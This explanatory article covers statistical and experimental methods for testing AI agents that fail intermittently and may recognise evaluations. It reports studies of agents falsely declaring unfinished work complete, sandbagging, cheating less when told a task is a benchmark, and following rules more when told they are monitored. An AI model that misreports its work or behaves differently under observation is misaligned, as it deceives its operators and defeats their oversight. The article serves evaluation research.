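# Testing AI systems that fail intermittently and may recognise the test

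## Failures that come and go, and systems that notice a test

An AI agent is a language model connected to software tools, such as a web browser or a database, that let it carry out a task over many steps. Suppose a wholesaler uses an agent every night to copy the day's orders into the accounting ledger, compare the totals and send the bookkeeper a message that the job is done. The agent does this correctly for 199 nights. On the 200th night it copies most of the orders, skips the comparison and sends the same message. Nobody has changed the model, the instructions or the software, and that night's orders look like any others.

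The wholesaler is invented, but false reports of this kind are well documented. *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (2026) found that 69.3 per cent of the unfaithful claims it classified overstated the success of a task, most often by describing unfinished work as complete. *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (2026) studied agents that had to review a set of files. When the agents delegated a review and left it incomplete, they did not disclose the gap in 83 to 100 per cent of runs, depending on the model.

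The usual response to an intermittent failure is to run the job again many times and record more of what the agent does. But the failure may not recur for hundreds of attempts, and the agent may behave differently if it recognises that it is being tested.

### What happens in a run

A language model produces text one token at a time, a token being a word or a piece of one. The model computes a score zᵢ for every token in its vocabulary, and the software turns the scores into probabilities:

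pᵢ = exp(zᵢ/T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ/T)

T is the temperature, which the operator sets. A low temperature concentrates the probability on the highest-scoring tokens, and a high one spreads it out. The software draws one token at random according to these probabilities and appends it to the text, and the model then computes new scores for the longer text. Because each token affects the scores that follow, two attempts that start from identical text can diverge at a single unlikely token and produce different results.

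A *run* is one complete attempt by a system at one task. In an agent's run, the model writes some reasoning and a command for a tool, then reads the tool's result before writing again. Huo, Pan and Roychoudhury (2026), in *Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment*, note that runs on software-repair tasks often exceed 40 steps, and that one bad early step can spoil everything after it. Small risks therefore add up. If an agent takes 40 steps and has an independent 1 in 8,000 chance of going irrecoverably wrong at each, it fails on about one run in 200, without any special trigger.

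An operator can remove the randomness in choosing tokens by always taking the top-scoring one, but tool results, clock times and file contents will still vary between runs.

The *transcript* is the full record of a run: inputs, reasoning text, tool calls, tool results and output. In the wholesaler's case, the final message is identical on all 200 nights, and only the transcript shows that the agent never compared the totals. Huo and colleagues point out that many agent failures are visible only in the transcript. But even a complete transcript contains only the text that the software generated, not the other continuations it might have generated at the same point.

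### Fault and failure

*Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing* (Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues, 2004) defines three terms that engineers who work on dependable computing use to trace what went wrong. A *failure* is an event in which a system's service deviates from correct service. An *error* is the part of the system's state that may lead to a failure. A *fault* is the "adjudged or hypothesized cause" of the error.

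On the 200th night, the failure is the incomplete ledger and false message that reach the bookkeeper. The error might be a line in the agent's reasoning text where it claims that the totals agree. The fault is whatever made the agent likely enough to write that line. One candidate is training that rewards the appearance of a finished job. *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* offers this as a possible explanation of overclaiming but does not test it, so until someone does, it is a fault only in the "hypothesized" sense.

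Avižienis and colleagues also separate failures that a system signals from failures that it does not. A false report of success is an unsignalled failure, so the count of 199 good nights is reliable only if somebody checked the ledger each time. The agent's own report is a poor substitute for that check. *Constructing Challenging Browser-Use Tasks by Controlled Environment Interventions* (2026) describes tests in which researchers deliberately disturbed the websites on which agents worked. Four of the six text-based agents ended practically every disturbed run by declaring the task complete, and between 54 and 85 per cent of those runs had failed.

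Faults also differ in how long they last and how easily they can be observed. A permanent fault, such as an unchecked memory buffer in a program, stays in the system until someone removes it. A transient fault is present only for a time, as when a burst of radiation disturbs a circuit. Avižienis and colleagues classify transient physical faults as intermittent, along with what they call elusive design faults. An elusive fault may be in the software permanently but stay dormant until a rare combination of internal state and outside requests activates it, and engineers cannot reliably reproduce that combination. Avižienis and colleagues classify most of the faults left in large, complex software as elusive.

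*Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* describes a coding agent that wrote a permanent fault that could appear intermittent. The task was to give newly created, rebuilt and recovered database tables the same indexes. Two tests passed, and the agent announced that all tasks were complete. But whenever a table's primary or foreign key was already composite (made of several columns), the code stopped before ensuring that the indexes existed. A user who didn't know about composite keys would see only that indexes were sometimes missing.

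The fault in a language model is usually unknown, so it is more practical to apply the word "intermittent" to what people can observe. An *intermittent failure* occurs on some runs and not on others when the known conditions are the same. Whether a failure counts as intermittent therefore depends partly on what the observer knows. In the browser study, an agent built on Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro submitted a product return, received a success message that the researchers had forged, and declared the job finished without checking the order. The same agent passed in the matched run on an undisturbed site. Someone who saw only the two results would call the failure intermittent and unexplained, but the researchers could explain it because they knew about the forged message.

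A failure is "unexplained" only relative to what the investigator knows, so the label can stop applying without any change in the system. The wholesaler's record fits at least two accounts. The agent may have a one-in-200 chance of filing a false report each night, whatever the orders. Or it may file one every time the ledger's connection drops halfway through a write, which happens on one night in 200. The *failure rate*, meaning the probability that a run fails for a stated system, task mix and setting, is 0.5 per cent either way, but the repairs differ. A more reliable connection would prevent the false reports only in the second case. Huo and colleagues add that several such factors can also interact to cause a failure, and that developers often cannot tell which case they have.

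Trying again does not show which explanation is correct, because a retry will almost certainly succeed under either one. The success may also persuade the wholesaler that the problem has gone away.

### What a system can do and what it tends to do

A *capability test* measures what a system can do, such as whether an agent can reconcile a ledger. A *propensity test* measures what a system tends to do when it could also do something else, such as whether an agent that failed to reconcile the ledger admits it. One genuine success is enough to show that a capability exists, but one honest report shows very little about how often, and in which circumstances, an agent reports honestly. The false report on the 200th night is mainly a question of propensity, since an agent that compared the totals on 199 nights can evidently do so.

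Both kinds of test go wrong if the system behaves differently in a test than in *real use*, which is work for actual users or operators (also called "deployment"). According to Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) in *EvalDetectBench*, a model may underperform on purpose in a capability test, which researchers call sandbagging, or cheat by exploiting its knowledge that the task is a test. In a propensity test, it may behave well because someone is testing it, or badly because it detects that actions in a simulation have no consequences. *Evaluation Awareness*, an analysis by the policy institute IAPS, describes how such errors can affect release decisions. A developer that misses sandbagging may release a dangerous model with too few safeguards, and one that mistakes good test behaviour for a settled tendency may give autonomy to a model that will misuse it.

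### Recognising a test, recognising a monitor

*Evaluation awareness* is a system's ability to tell that an interaction is part of a test and not real use. The term refers only to this ability and does not imply consciousness. Li and colleagues separate the ability from the propensity to consider whether a test is under way and to act on the answer. *Disentangling Verbalized Evaluation Awareness and Refusal through Neuron-Level Intervention* (2026) stresses the difference between recognising a test and saying so in the reasoning text. A transcript that doesn't mention a test is therefore weak evidence that the model did not recognise one.

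*Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026) explains that a model may internally encode the difference between a test and real use without changing its behaviour, and that a superficial formatting cue may change a model's behaviour even if the model has no general internal representation of "test". In a small experiment reported in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) gave two successive Anthropic models a task that invited cheating, with and without an opening line saying that the environment belonged to a benchmark of agent behaviour. The line cut the newer model's cheating from 34 to 7 per cent of runs, but its predecessor's only from 57 to 53 per cent. Both models were given the same plain statement, so the gap is more likely to lie in what they did with the information than in whether they had it. The result comes from one environment and a few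 days' work, and its author calls it very tentative.

*Monitoring awareness* is a system's ability to tell that someone is watching or recording its actions, in a test or in real use. It is easy to confuse with evaluation awareness because tests usually involve both. Either can occur without the other, since a company may monitor every real transaction and a tester may tell an agent that nobody is looking. *AI Knows When It's Being Watched* (2026) also separates the effect of being monitored from the effect of having an audience. Some agents learned that university researchers were observing and recording the session, while others learned that the researchers were the intended audience but that nobody was monitoring the session.

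Fadelli's *AI models can answer differently when told they are being watched* reports an experiment by Ray, Srivastava and colleagues in which ten language models had to choose between following a rule and expressing a value such as sympathy. The models followed the rule more often when told that their answers might be monitored, by about 5 to 50 percentage points depending on the model. The dilemmas were artificial, with two options each, so the size of the effect may not carry over to an agent at work. Still, if the wholesaler's bookkeeper adds a notice to the agent's instructions that all actions are now logged, the false reports may stop only while the notice is there. Logging that leaves no trace in anything the agent reads avoids this problem.

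### Why more runs are not enough

Repeating a test reduces random error but does not correct for a difference between behaviour in the test and behaviour in real use. If a bathroom scale reads two kilograms light, the average of a hundred weighings will be precise but still two kilograms too low. Similarly, ten thousand rehearsals of the ledger job would give a close estimate of how often the agent files a false report in rehearsals. If the agent checks its totals more carefully in rehearsals than on working nights, that estimate will be too low for working nights, however many more rehearsals are run.

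Evaluation awareness is only one possible cause of such a difference. The rehearsal ledger may be smaller than the real one, or its connection may never drop. *Trust and Task Completion in the World of Consumer AI Agents* (2026) similarly warns, about its own statistics, that repeats measure variation between runs of the same task and add no evidence about other tasks.

Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026) write in *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* that a central assumption of testing is that behaviour under test is informative about behaviour in real use. They recount a case in which an outside evaluator declined to issue an alignment assessment of a leading model, on the grounds that the results were unreliable because the model so often stated that it was in a test. Running the same tests more times would not have solved this problem.

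Tests can also make systems look worse than they are in real use. *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026) compared six OpenAI models and found that all of them handled safety-relevant decisions less well in tests than in comparable real use. According to OpenAI's *How we measure alignment*, the models that scored better in the test still tended to do better in real use. A biased test may therefore rank systems usefully even though it misstates how often each of them fails. A ranking is of little use to the wholesaler, who has one agent and wants to know its failure rate.

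The wholesaler's problem contains several separate questions, and they call for different kinds of evidence.

| Kind of evidence | Question about the ledger agent |
|---|---|
| Statistical theory | How many runs does it take to see the failure again, to bound its rate, or to confirm a repair? |
| Repeated-run experiments | How much do agents of this kind vary between identical attempts? |
| Forecasting and targeted sampling | How often would the failure occur if it is too rare to reproduce by repetition? |
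| Instrumented runs | At which step did the run go wrong, and what caused it? |
| Measurements of test recognition | Can the agent tell a rehearsal from a working night? |
| Experiments that vary the signs of a test | Does the agent behave differently when it recognises a rehearsal? |
| Observation of real use | How often do false reports reach the bookkeeper? |

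## Theory: how many runs it takes to find a failure, bound it and confirm a fix

After one false report in 200 nights, the wholesaler may want to see the failure again, put an upper bound on how often it happens, or check that a repair has worked. Probability theory gives the number of runs needed for each purpose under three assumptions: every run has the same probability of failing (a stable rate), the result of one run carries no information about another's (independence), and whoever checks the runs always classifies them correctly as passes or failures (a reliable judgement).

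### Seeing the failure again

Let p be the failure rate. A single run passes with probability 1 − p, so n independent runs all pass with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. The chance of at least one failure is the remainder:

P = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

Solving for n gives n = ln(1 − P) / ln(1 − p). For a failure rate p of 1 per cent and a 95 per cent chance P of seeing at least one failure, n is ln 0.05 / ln 0.99 = 298.07, which rounds up to 299 runs. A tester who stops after 100 runs has a 37 per cent chance of seeing no failures.

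| Failure rate | Runs for a 50% chance of seeing a failure | Runs for a 95% chance | Runs for a 99% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 14 | 59 | 90 |
| 1% | 69 | 299 | 459 |
| 0.5% | 139 | 598 | 919 |
| 0.1% | 693 | 2,995 | 4,603 |

If the ledger agent's true failure rate is one night in 200, the wholesaler needs 598 nights, or about 20 months, for a 95 per cent chance of seeing another failure. But one failure is too few to estimate the rate well. The exact 95 per cent confidence interval for one failure in 200 runs (roughly, the range of rates compatible with that record) is about 0.01 to 2.8 per cent. For the same chance of seeing another failure, the wholesaler needs about 110 runs at the highest of those rates and more than 23,000 at the lowest. Plain repetition takes too many runs at the lowest rates, so forecasting and targeted sampling are needed there.

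Lowering the temperature to make an agent more consistent, in the hope of saving runs, changes the behaviour under test. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, therefore advises against it unless the lower temperature is itself the object of study. At temperature zero the agent always takes the top-scoring token, so a failure that begins with a token of 1 per cent probability disappears from the test but not from real use. The average score can also shift. Miller describes a true/false test on which a model's chance of answering correctly is spread evenly across the questions, from one third to certainty. The model's expected score is 67 per cent at the normal temperature and 75 per cent at zero.

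### What a clean record proves

Suppose the agent completes n runs without a failure. Its failure rate may still be above zero, but a high rate would make such a record unlikely. The 95 per cent upper bound is the rate at which a clean record would have only a 5 per cent chance:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) ≈ −p, so p ≈ 3/n, which is known as the rule of three. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, recommended it to surgeons for series of more than 30 patients. Some surgeons at the time were claiming zero mortality for their series of operations. At 30 patients, the rule gives a bound of 10 per cent and the exact calculation gives 9.5 per cent.

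Only the numerator changes for other confidence levels, to 2.3 for 90 per cent and 4.6 for 99 per cent. *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies transitioning therapies* suggests that being able to choose the confidence level may be important in small medical pilot studies.

After 300 clean runs the upper bound is 1 per cent, but lower rates fit the record better. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* warns that using a cautious upper bound in later predictions or decisions can backfire. A wholesaler who assumes a 1 per cent rate will plan for three or four false reports a year, which may be far too many. The paper recommends a Bayesian calculation, which combines the record with whatever the investigator already knows about the likely rate. An investigator who knows nothing still has to choose a starting assumption, and that choice affects the estimate.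 If every rate from 0 to 100 per cent is equally plausible beforehand, the expected rate after 300 clean runs is 0.33 per cent. With the Jeffreys prior, another standard assumption for an investigator who knows nothing, it is 0.17 per cent.

To confirm a repair, the wholesaler can calculate how likely a clean record would be if the repair had done nothing. An agent with a 0.5 per cent failure rate gets through 200 nights without a failure 37 per cent of the time, so 200 clean nights are weak evidence that the repair worked. That chance falls below 5 per cent only after 598 nights. Even then, the upper bound on the new failure rate is 0.5 per cent, the same as the old rate, so the record supports the claim that the repair helped but doesn't show that the fault is gone. To show that the rate has fallen to at most a tenth of its old value, the wholesaler needs about 6,000 clean runs.

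A plan that allows no failures will also reject some good repairs. If a repair cuts the failure rate from 1 per cent to 0.1 per cent, the repaired agent still has a 26 per cent chance of failing at least once in 299 runs. The tester can reduce this risk by deciding in advance to accept one failure. The upper bound after one failure is about 4.7/n, so keeping it at 1 per cent takes about 475 runs. This plan would reject the repaired agent only about 8 per cent of the time.

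### Comparing two failure rates

A direct comparison of two versions, with both rates unknown, takes many more runs. Suppose versions with failure rates p₁ and p₂ each complete n runs. The difference between their observed rates has a standard error (the typical size of its chance variation) of

√([p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / n)

A tester who accepts a 5 per cent risk of a false alarm declares a difference only when the observed one exceeds 1.96 standard errors. If the true difference is exactly that large, chance will push the observed one below the line half the time. To detect it 80 per cent of the time, which statisticians call 80 per cent power, the true difference must be a further 0.84 standard errors above the line. This gives

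n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

For rates of 1 and 2 per cent, n is 7.85 × 0.0295 / 0.0001, or about 2,300 runs for each version. *AgentAssay* (Bhardwaj, 2026), which proposes a method for testing agents after each change, uses the same formula with 1.645 in place of 1.96 because it tests only for deterioration. That lowers the number to about 1,800. Rates of 10 and 20 per cent also differ by a factor of two, but separating them takes only about 200 runs per version because the absolute difference is ten times larger.

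Testers can save runs by giving both versions the same tasks and comparing the results task by task. This removes the variation that comes from some tasks being harder for both versions. By Miller's formula, pairing halves the variance of the difference when the two versions' scores are equally spread and have a correlation of 0.5. (Miller's worked example puts the saving at a third, but that is an arithmetic slip.)

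If the money runs out before the result is clear, the correct verdict may be "inconclusive", which Bhardwaj adds to pass and fail for cases where the confidence interval includes the required rate. For example, suppose an agent must succeed at least 85 per cent of the time and succeeds on 45 runs out of 50. The interval runs from about 79 to 96 per cent, so the result is inconclusive. With the same 90 per cent success rate over 200 runs, the lower end of the interval is just above 85 per cent, so the agent passes.

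Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026), in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, made a similar calculation for coding agents. At the typical noise level they measured, a tester needs nine passes through a fixed set of 500 tasks to detect a two-point improvement in the success rate, and 36 passes, or 18,000 runs per agent, to detect a one-point improvement. Even 18,000 runs would show only which agent does better on those 500 tasks.

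### Why repeating the same tasks adds so little

The wholesaler could run the ledger job 600 times in a weekend on a copy of one night's orders, but a failure that depends on something in another night's orders would never appear.

The *intraclass correlation*, r, measures how much this matters. It is the share of the total variation in results that comes from differences between tasks:

r = between-task variance / (between-task variance + within-task variance)

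For an agent that fails on 1 per cent of its runs overall, r is 0 if every task fails at that rate. It is 1 if one task in 100 fails every time and the others never fail, in which case repeating a task adds nothing to its first result. The measure is common in medicine, where patients from the same clinic (a *cluster*) tend to resemble each other, as *Intra-cluster correlation coefficients in primary care patients with type 2 diabetes* explains. In *Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations*, Mustahsan, Lim and colleagues found values between about 0.30 and 0.77 for AI agents on research and reasoning tasks.

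They also give the variance of an average over N tasks with m runs each, which is the between-task variance divided by N plus the within-task variance divided by Nm. If σ² is the total variance, the between-task part is rσ² and the within-task part is (1 − r)σ². The variance of the average is then

(σ² / Nm) × [1 + (m − 1)r]

The first factor is the variance that Nm fully independent runs would have. The second, 1 + (m − 1)r, is the *design effect*, the factor by which clustering inflates it. For 100 tasks run 10 times each at r = 0.5, the design effect is 1 + 9 × 0.5 = 5.5. The 1,000 runs therefore carry only as much information about the wider population of tasks as 1,000 / 5.5, or about 182, independent runs. Other ways of spending the same 1,000 runs give very different results:

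| Tasks | Runs per task | Design effect at r = 0.5 | Equivalent independent runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1 | 1 | 1,000 |
| 500 | 2 | 1.5 | 667 |
| 100 | 10 | 5.5 | 182 |
| 10 | 100 | 50.5 | 20 |

With 100 tasks at r = 0.5, no number of repeats can raise the equivalent number of independent runs above 200. New tasks are therefore more useful than more repeats for as long as the tester can find them. Survey designers make the same choice. *Intra-cluster correlation coefficients in adults with diabetes in primary care practices* describes a study that collected cheap laboratory data from about 121 patients per practice but limited the more expensive interviews to an average of 14.5 patients per practice.

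Testers who ignore clustering overstate their precision. Miller found that, on a reading test with several questions per passage, the correct standard error was three times the naive one. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites Messing's finding that typical testing software reports standard errors 40 to 60 per cent too small. Mustahsan and colleagues make this mistake in one formula, which treats all runs as independent, but their formula for the variance of the average is correct.

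Clustering also raises the upper bound given by the rule of three. A thousand independent runs without a failure put the failure rate below 0.3 per cent. If the runs come from 100 tasks and r is 0.5, the bound is about 1.6 per cent. The tester has to take r from earlier experience, because a record without failures contains no variation from which to estimate it.

None of this applies to an agent that does one unchanging task, because there is no wider population of tasks to generalise to. Repeated runs of that task are the right evidence.

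### When to run the tests

The calculations so far assume a constant failure rate. Suppose a fault is active for two hours, starting at an unpredictable time of day, and makes 16 per cent of requests fail while it lasts. A single daily test has a 2-in-24 chance of running during the fault and, if it does, a 16 per cent chance of failing, so it detects 1.3 per cent of these faults. Hourly testing puts two tests inside the two hours, and the chance that at least one fails is 1 − 0.84², or 29 per cent. Testing every five minutes puts 24 tests inside them and raises the chance to 1 − 0.84²⁴, or 98.5 per cent.

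A tester who can run only 24 tests a day still has to decide how to space them. Each of the 24-test schedules below places two tests inside the window on average, but they differ in how often they catch the fault.

| Schedule | Tests per day | Chance of detecting the episode |
|---|---|---|
| One daily test | 1 | 1.3% |
| One burst of 24 tests | 24 | 8.2% |
| 24 tests at random times | 24 | 27.5% |
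| 24 tests, evenly spaced | 24 | 29.4% |
| One test every five minutes | 288 | 98.5% |

The burst does badly because it usually misses the window, and when it doesn't, most of its tests are redundant after the first failure. It is more useful once there is reason to think a fault is active, because twenty-four tests in quick succession will then almost certainly confirm the fault and give a rough estimate of its rate.

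Random timing is slightly less efficient than even spacing here because the tests sometimes bunch together, but it helps when the fault follows a timetable. If a scheduled backup disturbs the agent's database from twenty past to half past every hour, tests on the hour will never find the problem. Each test at a random time has a one-in-six chance of falling inside a disturbed period, so at the same 16 per cent failure rate, 24 of them have a 48 per cent chance of catching the problem in a day. Running one test at a random minute within each hour is a good compromise. It detects the two-hour fault about 29.1 per cent of the time, almost as often as even spacing, and cannot synchronise with an hourly timetable.

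The two-hour fault has an average failure rate of 1.3 per cent over the day. With that rate and n = 24, the detection formula gives 27.5 per cent, which is correct for randomly timed tests but greatly overstates the chance of detection for a burst of tests. An average rate is therefore safe to use only if the test times are unrelated to the fault.

Frequent tests may also not be independent. Suppose the 16 per cent failure rate occurs because 16 per cent of users connect to a faulty server and stay connected to it. A tester who always uses the same account will see either every test in the window fail or none, so the chance of detection is 16 per cent whether the tester runs two tests or 24. Switching accounts between tests restores the 98.5 per cent chance of detection with 24 tests.

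### When to stop

One good result is weak evidence that a fix worked. If the agent fails on 20 per cent of runs, a useless change to its instructions will pass a single test 80 per cent of the time. Ten clean runs are better evidence, since a useless change passes all ten only 11 per cent of the time. But a team that tests five useless changes ten times each has a 43 per cent chance of adopting at least one of them.

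Restarting the count after each failure leads to the same error. At a failure rate of 1 per cent, any given batch of 299 runs is unlikely to be clean, but an unrepaired agent that keeps running will produce 299 clean runs in a row after about 1,900 runs on average. A tester who waits for that streak and ignores the earlier failures will eventually accept any repair, even one that has no effect.

Stopping at the first failure distorts the estimate in the other direction. Suppose many teams test an agent with a true failure rate of 1 per cent, and each stops at its first failure and reports a rate of one divided by its number of runs. The average reported rate is about 4.7 per cent, because teams that see a failure early report very high rates. The wholesaler's figure of one in 200 has the same weakness if nobody examined the record until something went wrong.

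One remedy is to fix the number of runs in advance and keep to it, but this can waste runs when the answer becomes clear early. Wald's sequential probability ratio test, which Bhardwaj adapts for agents, accounts for repeated checks. The tester names two failure rates, for example 0.1 per cent for a repaired agent and 1 per cent for an unrepaired one, and tracks how many times more probable the results are under the first rate than under the second. This ratio starts at 1. Each clean run multiplies it by 0.999/0.99, or about 1.009, and each failure multiplies it by 0.001/0.01, or 0.1. With a 5 per cent risk of error in each direction, the tester accepts the repair when the ratio reaches 19 and rejects it when the ratio falls to 1/19.

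An unbroken series of passes leads to acceptance after 326 runs. One failure adds about 254 runs to that, and two failures within the first 185 runs lead to rejection. The average saving over a fixed number of runs can be large. When the choice is between success rates of 90 and 80 per cent, with error risks of 5 and 10 per cent, Bhardwaj's formulas give an average of about 54 runs whichever rate is the true one. A comparable fixed plan needs about 100. (The worked example in *AgentAssay* gives 34 runs for the lower rate, which doesn't follow from its own formula.)

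Wald's test requires the tester to fix the stopping rule in advance. *Agent Behavioral Contracts II* (2026) describes newer methods that remain valid whenever the tester stops, which can be understood as a bet. The tester stakes one unit on the claim that the failure rate is below 1 per cent. Each passing run multiplies the stake by the same factor of 1.009, and each failure multiplies it by the same factor of 0.1. If the claim is false, the stake cannot grow on average, and the chance that it will ever reach 20 is at most one in 20. The tester can therefore check after every run, pause, or continue after a failure, and still assert the claim at 95 per cent confidence once the stake reaches 20. With no failures this takes 332 runs, 33 more than the fixed plan.

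*Predicting fixed-sample test decisions enables anytime-valid inference* (Holmes and Walker, 2026) describes how to stop an ordinary test before it reaches its planned number of observations. After each observation, the procedure calculates the probability that the completed test would reject the hypothesis of no effect, assuming that hypothesis is true for the remaining data. The tester stops when this probability is high enough. Holmes and Walker developed the procedure with clinical trials in mind, where stopping early can bring patients a better treatment sooner.

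### When the check itself makes mistakes

Thousands of transcripts are too many for people to read, so testers often use a second language model as a judge. Feng, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Noisy but Valid*, show how the judge's mistakes alter the measured rate. Let TPR be the share of real failures that the judge flags, and FPR the share of good runs that it flags by mistake. Then

judged failure rate = FPR + (TPR − FPR) × true failure rate

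If a judge catches 90 per cent of failures and wrongly flags 2 per cent of good runs, a tester who demands 300 runs without a flag will almost never approve even a perfect agent. True failure rates of 1 and 2 per cent will appear as 2.9 and 3.8 per cent. This gap is smaller and the false flags add noise, so telling the two rates apart takes about 6,500 runs per version instead of the 2,300 needed with a perfect judge.

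Feng and colleagues correct for this by having people label a small sample of runs to estimate the judge's two error rates. They then make the pass mark stricter to allow for the uncertainty in those estimates. Their main illustration uses 100 human labels, 10,000 machine labels and a highest acceptable failure rate of 25 per cent. The method is much harder to apply to rare failures. If people check 100 good runs and the judge wrongly flags two of them, the estimated FPR of 2 per cent has a standard error of 1.4 points, which is more than the 1 per cent failure rate the tester is trying to measure.

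For rare failures it is more practical to have a person read every run that the judge flags. With the judge described above and a true rate of 1 per cent, that is about 290 transcripts out of 10,000. This removes the false alarms, but the failures that the judge missed remain undetected. If the judge catches only half of all failures, the rule-of-three bound doubles from 3/n to 6/n. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* similarly advises readers of medical trials that report no harm to ask how thoroughly the researchers looked for it. In the wholesaler's case, a short program can replace the language model as judge by comparing the ledger's totals with the day's orders.

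## Repeated-run experiments: how much AI systems vary between identical attempts

Testers can use theory to calculate how many runs they need, but they need experiments to learn how often agents fail and how unevenly the failures are spread across tasks. Several research groups have now run agents repeatedly on identical tasks. They mostly publish success rates, which can be subtracted from 100% to get failure rates.

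### At least one success, or all of them

*pass@k* is the probability that at least one of k attempts at a task succeeds, and the similarly named *pass^k* is the probability that all k succeed. Programmers use pass@k for code generation, where automatic tests can pick out a working program. *τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024) introduced pass^k for work such as customer service, where every attempt reaches a customer and a success with one doesn't make up for a failure with another.

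If each attempt succeeds independently with probability p, then

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

pass^k = pᵏ

An agent with an 80 per cent success rate has a 99.2 per cent chance of succeeding at least once in three attempts (pass@3) and a 51.2 per cent chance of succeeding in all three (pass^3). The ledger agent works correctly on 99.5 per cent of nights, so its chance of working correctly for 30 nights in a row (pass^30) is 86 per cent, and about one month in seven will contain a false report.

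Researchers average both measures over many tasks, and the averages depend on how the failures are spread. Two agents with the same 80 per cent success rate can look like this:

| Measure | Agent that succeeds 80% of the time on every task | Agent that always solves four tasks in five and never the fifth |
|---|---|---|
| pass@1 | 80% | 80% |
| pass@3 | 99.2% | 80% |
| pass^3 | 51.2% | 80% |

An operator can avoid giving the agent in the right-hand column tasks it cannot do. The other agent's failures are not predictable in this way, and testers can distinguish the two agents only by running each task more than once.

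To estimate pass^k, Yao and colleagues take all possible sets of k attempts from those they ran and calculate the share in which every attempt succeeded. With eight successes in ten attempts, 56 of the 120 possible sets of three contain only successes, so the estimate of pass^3 is 46.7 per cent. Cubing the observed 80 per cent success rate would give 51.2 per cent. Cubing gives too high an estimate on average, because an overestimate of the success rate raises its cube by more than an equal underestimate lowers it.

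In τ-bench, a language model plays a customer who wants, for example, to return a water bottle. The agent must follow a written policy as it updates a database, and a program compares the final database with the one correct result. OpenAI's GPT-4o, a leading model at the time, succeeded on about 61 per cent of attempts at the 115 retail tasks, but its pass^8 was only about 25 per cent. If its chance of success had been 61 per cent on every task, its pass^8 would have been 2 per cent. GPT-4o must therefore have solved some tasks nearly every time and others rarely, like a mixture of the two agents in the table.

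### How much agents vary

Bjarnason and colleagues ran coding agents 60,000 times and used the results to estimate how many runs are needed to compare agents. They paired each of three open-weight models (models that anyone can download) with each of two scaffolds, the software that passes tool results to the model and carries out its commands. Each of the six combinations attempted 500 software-repair tasks ten times at each of two temperatures. The gap between the best and worst of the ten passes through the 500 tasks ranged from 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points, depending on the model, scaffold and temperature. Developers usually publish the result of a single pass, so they could report any score between the worst and the best.

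Results varied much more on individual tasks than in the totals. With one of the scaffolds, DeepSWE-preview solved 34.4 per cent of tasks on an average attempt. Its pass@5 of 52.9 per cent and pass^5 of 15.5 per cent mean that, in five attempts, it would fail every time on about 47 per cent of tasks, succeed every time on 15.5 per cent, and give mixed results on the remaining 37 per cent. Devstral 2, which solved 63.5 per cent of tasks on average, gave mixed results on 27 per cent. Intermittent failure was therefore common for both agents, but at rates far above the wholesaler's one night in 200. Five repeats of the ledger job would have only a 2.5 per cent chance of catching a failure that rare.

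Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, studied commercial models. They tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between March 2024 and May 2026, on 165 general-assistant tasks from a benchmark called GAIA and 26 airline tasks from τ-bench. Each model attempted each task five times. For a task on which a share p̂ of the attempts succeeds, their measure of outcome consistency is

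(2p̂ − 1)²

A task's score is 1 if all five attempts agree, 0.36 if one differs from the other four, and 0.04 if they split three to two. A model's score is the average over its tasks.

*New Paper*, a post by Rabanser, Kapoor and Narayanan about an early version of the study, reported lower outcome consistency, of 30 to 75 per cent across 14 models. These figures came from 500 benchmark runs (each evidently covering a whole set of tasks, since five attempts at every task by 14 models already come to over 13,000). According to Princeton's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker*, the original formula wrongly gave zero to any task on which the five attempts did not all agree. The early figures were therefore in effect the share of tasks on which all five attempts agreed, which is useful to know but not what the researchers meant to report. The corrected scores in the tracker run from 0.55 to 0.87. The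 increase reflects the corrected formula rather than more consistent agents, although the team also added newer models and repaired the test software.

A high consistency score can mean that an agent reliably fails. The least accurate agent in the tracker succeeds on 16.7 per cent of attempts and has a consistency of 0.80, close to the 0.85 of an agent that succeeds on 80 per cent. Measuring consistency over five attempts also makes agents look slightly more consistent than they are. An agent whose success depended on a coin toss would score 0.2 on average, because five tosses can never split evenly and sometimes all land the same way.

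Rabanser and colleagues conclude that 24 months of rising accuracy brought only small improvements in reliability. This conclusion depends partly on how they built their overall score, which averages consistency with predictability and robustness. Eight of the 15 agents, including the least accurate, already have a perfect score for robustness to tool faults, so this part of the average had little room to rise. The four agents with accuracy above 74 per cent do better on outcome consistency alone, scoring between 0.81 and 0.87, while ten of the other eleven score 0.73 or less. Even a score of 0.87 leaves many tasks with mixed results, about one in five if every mixed task split four to one.

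### Longer tasks

An agent has more opportunities to fail on a longer task. Khanal, Tao and Zhou (2026), in *Beyond pass@1*, measured how success rates varied with task length, using ten open-weight models and 396 tasks in software engineering, web research and document processing. They sorted the tasks by how long a person would need. Each model attempted each task three times with each of two scaffolds, which produced 23,392 completed runs. With the simpler scaffold, the average success rate was 76.3 per cent on tasks of up to five minutes, 59.8 per cent on those of five to 30 minutes, 50.5 per cent on those of 30 minutes to two hours, and 52.1 per cent on longer ones.

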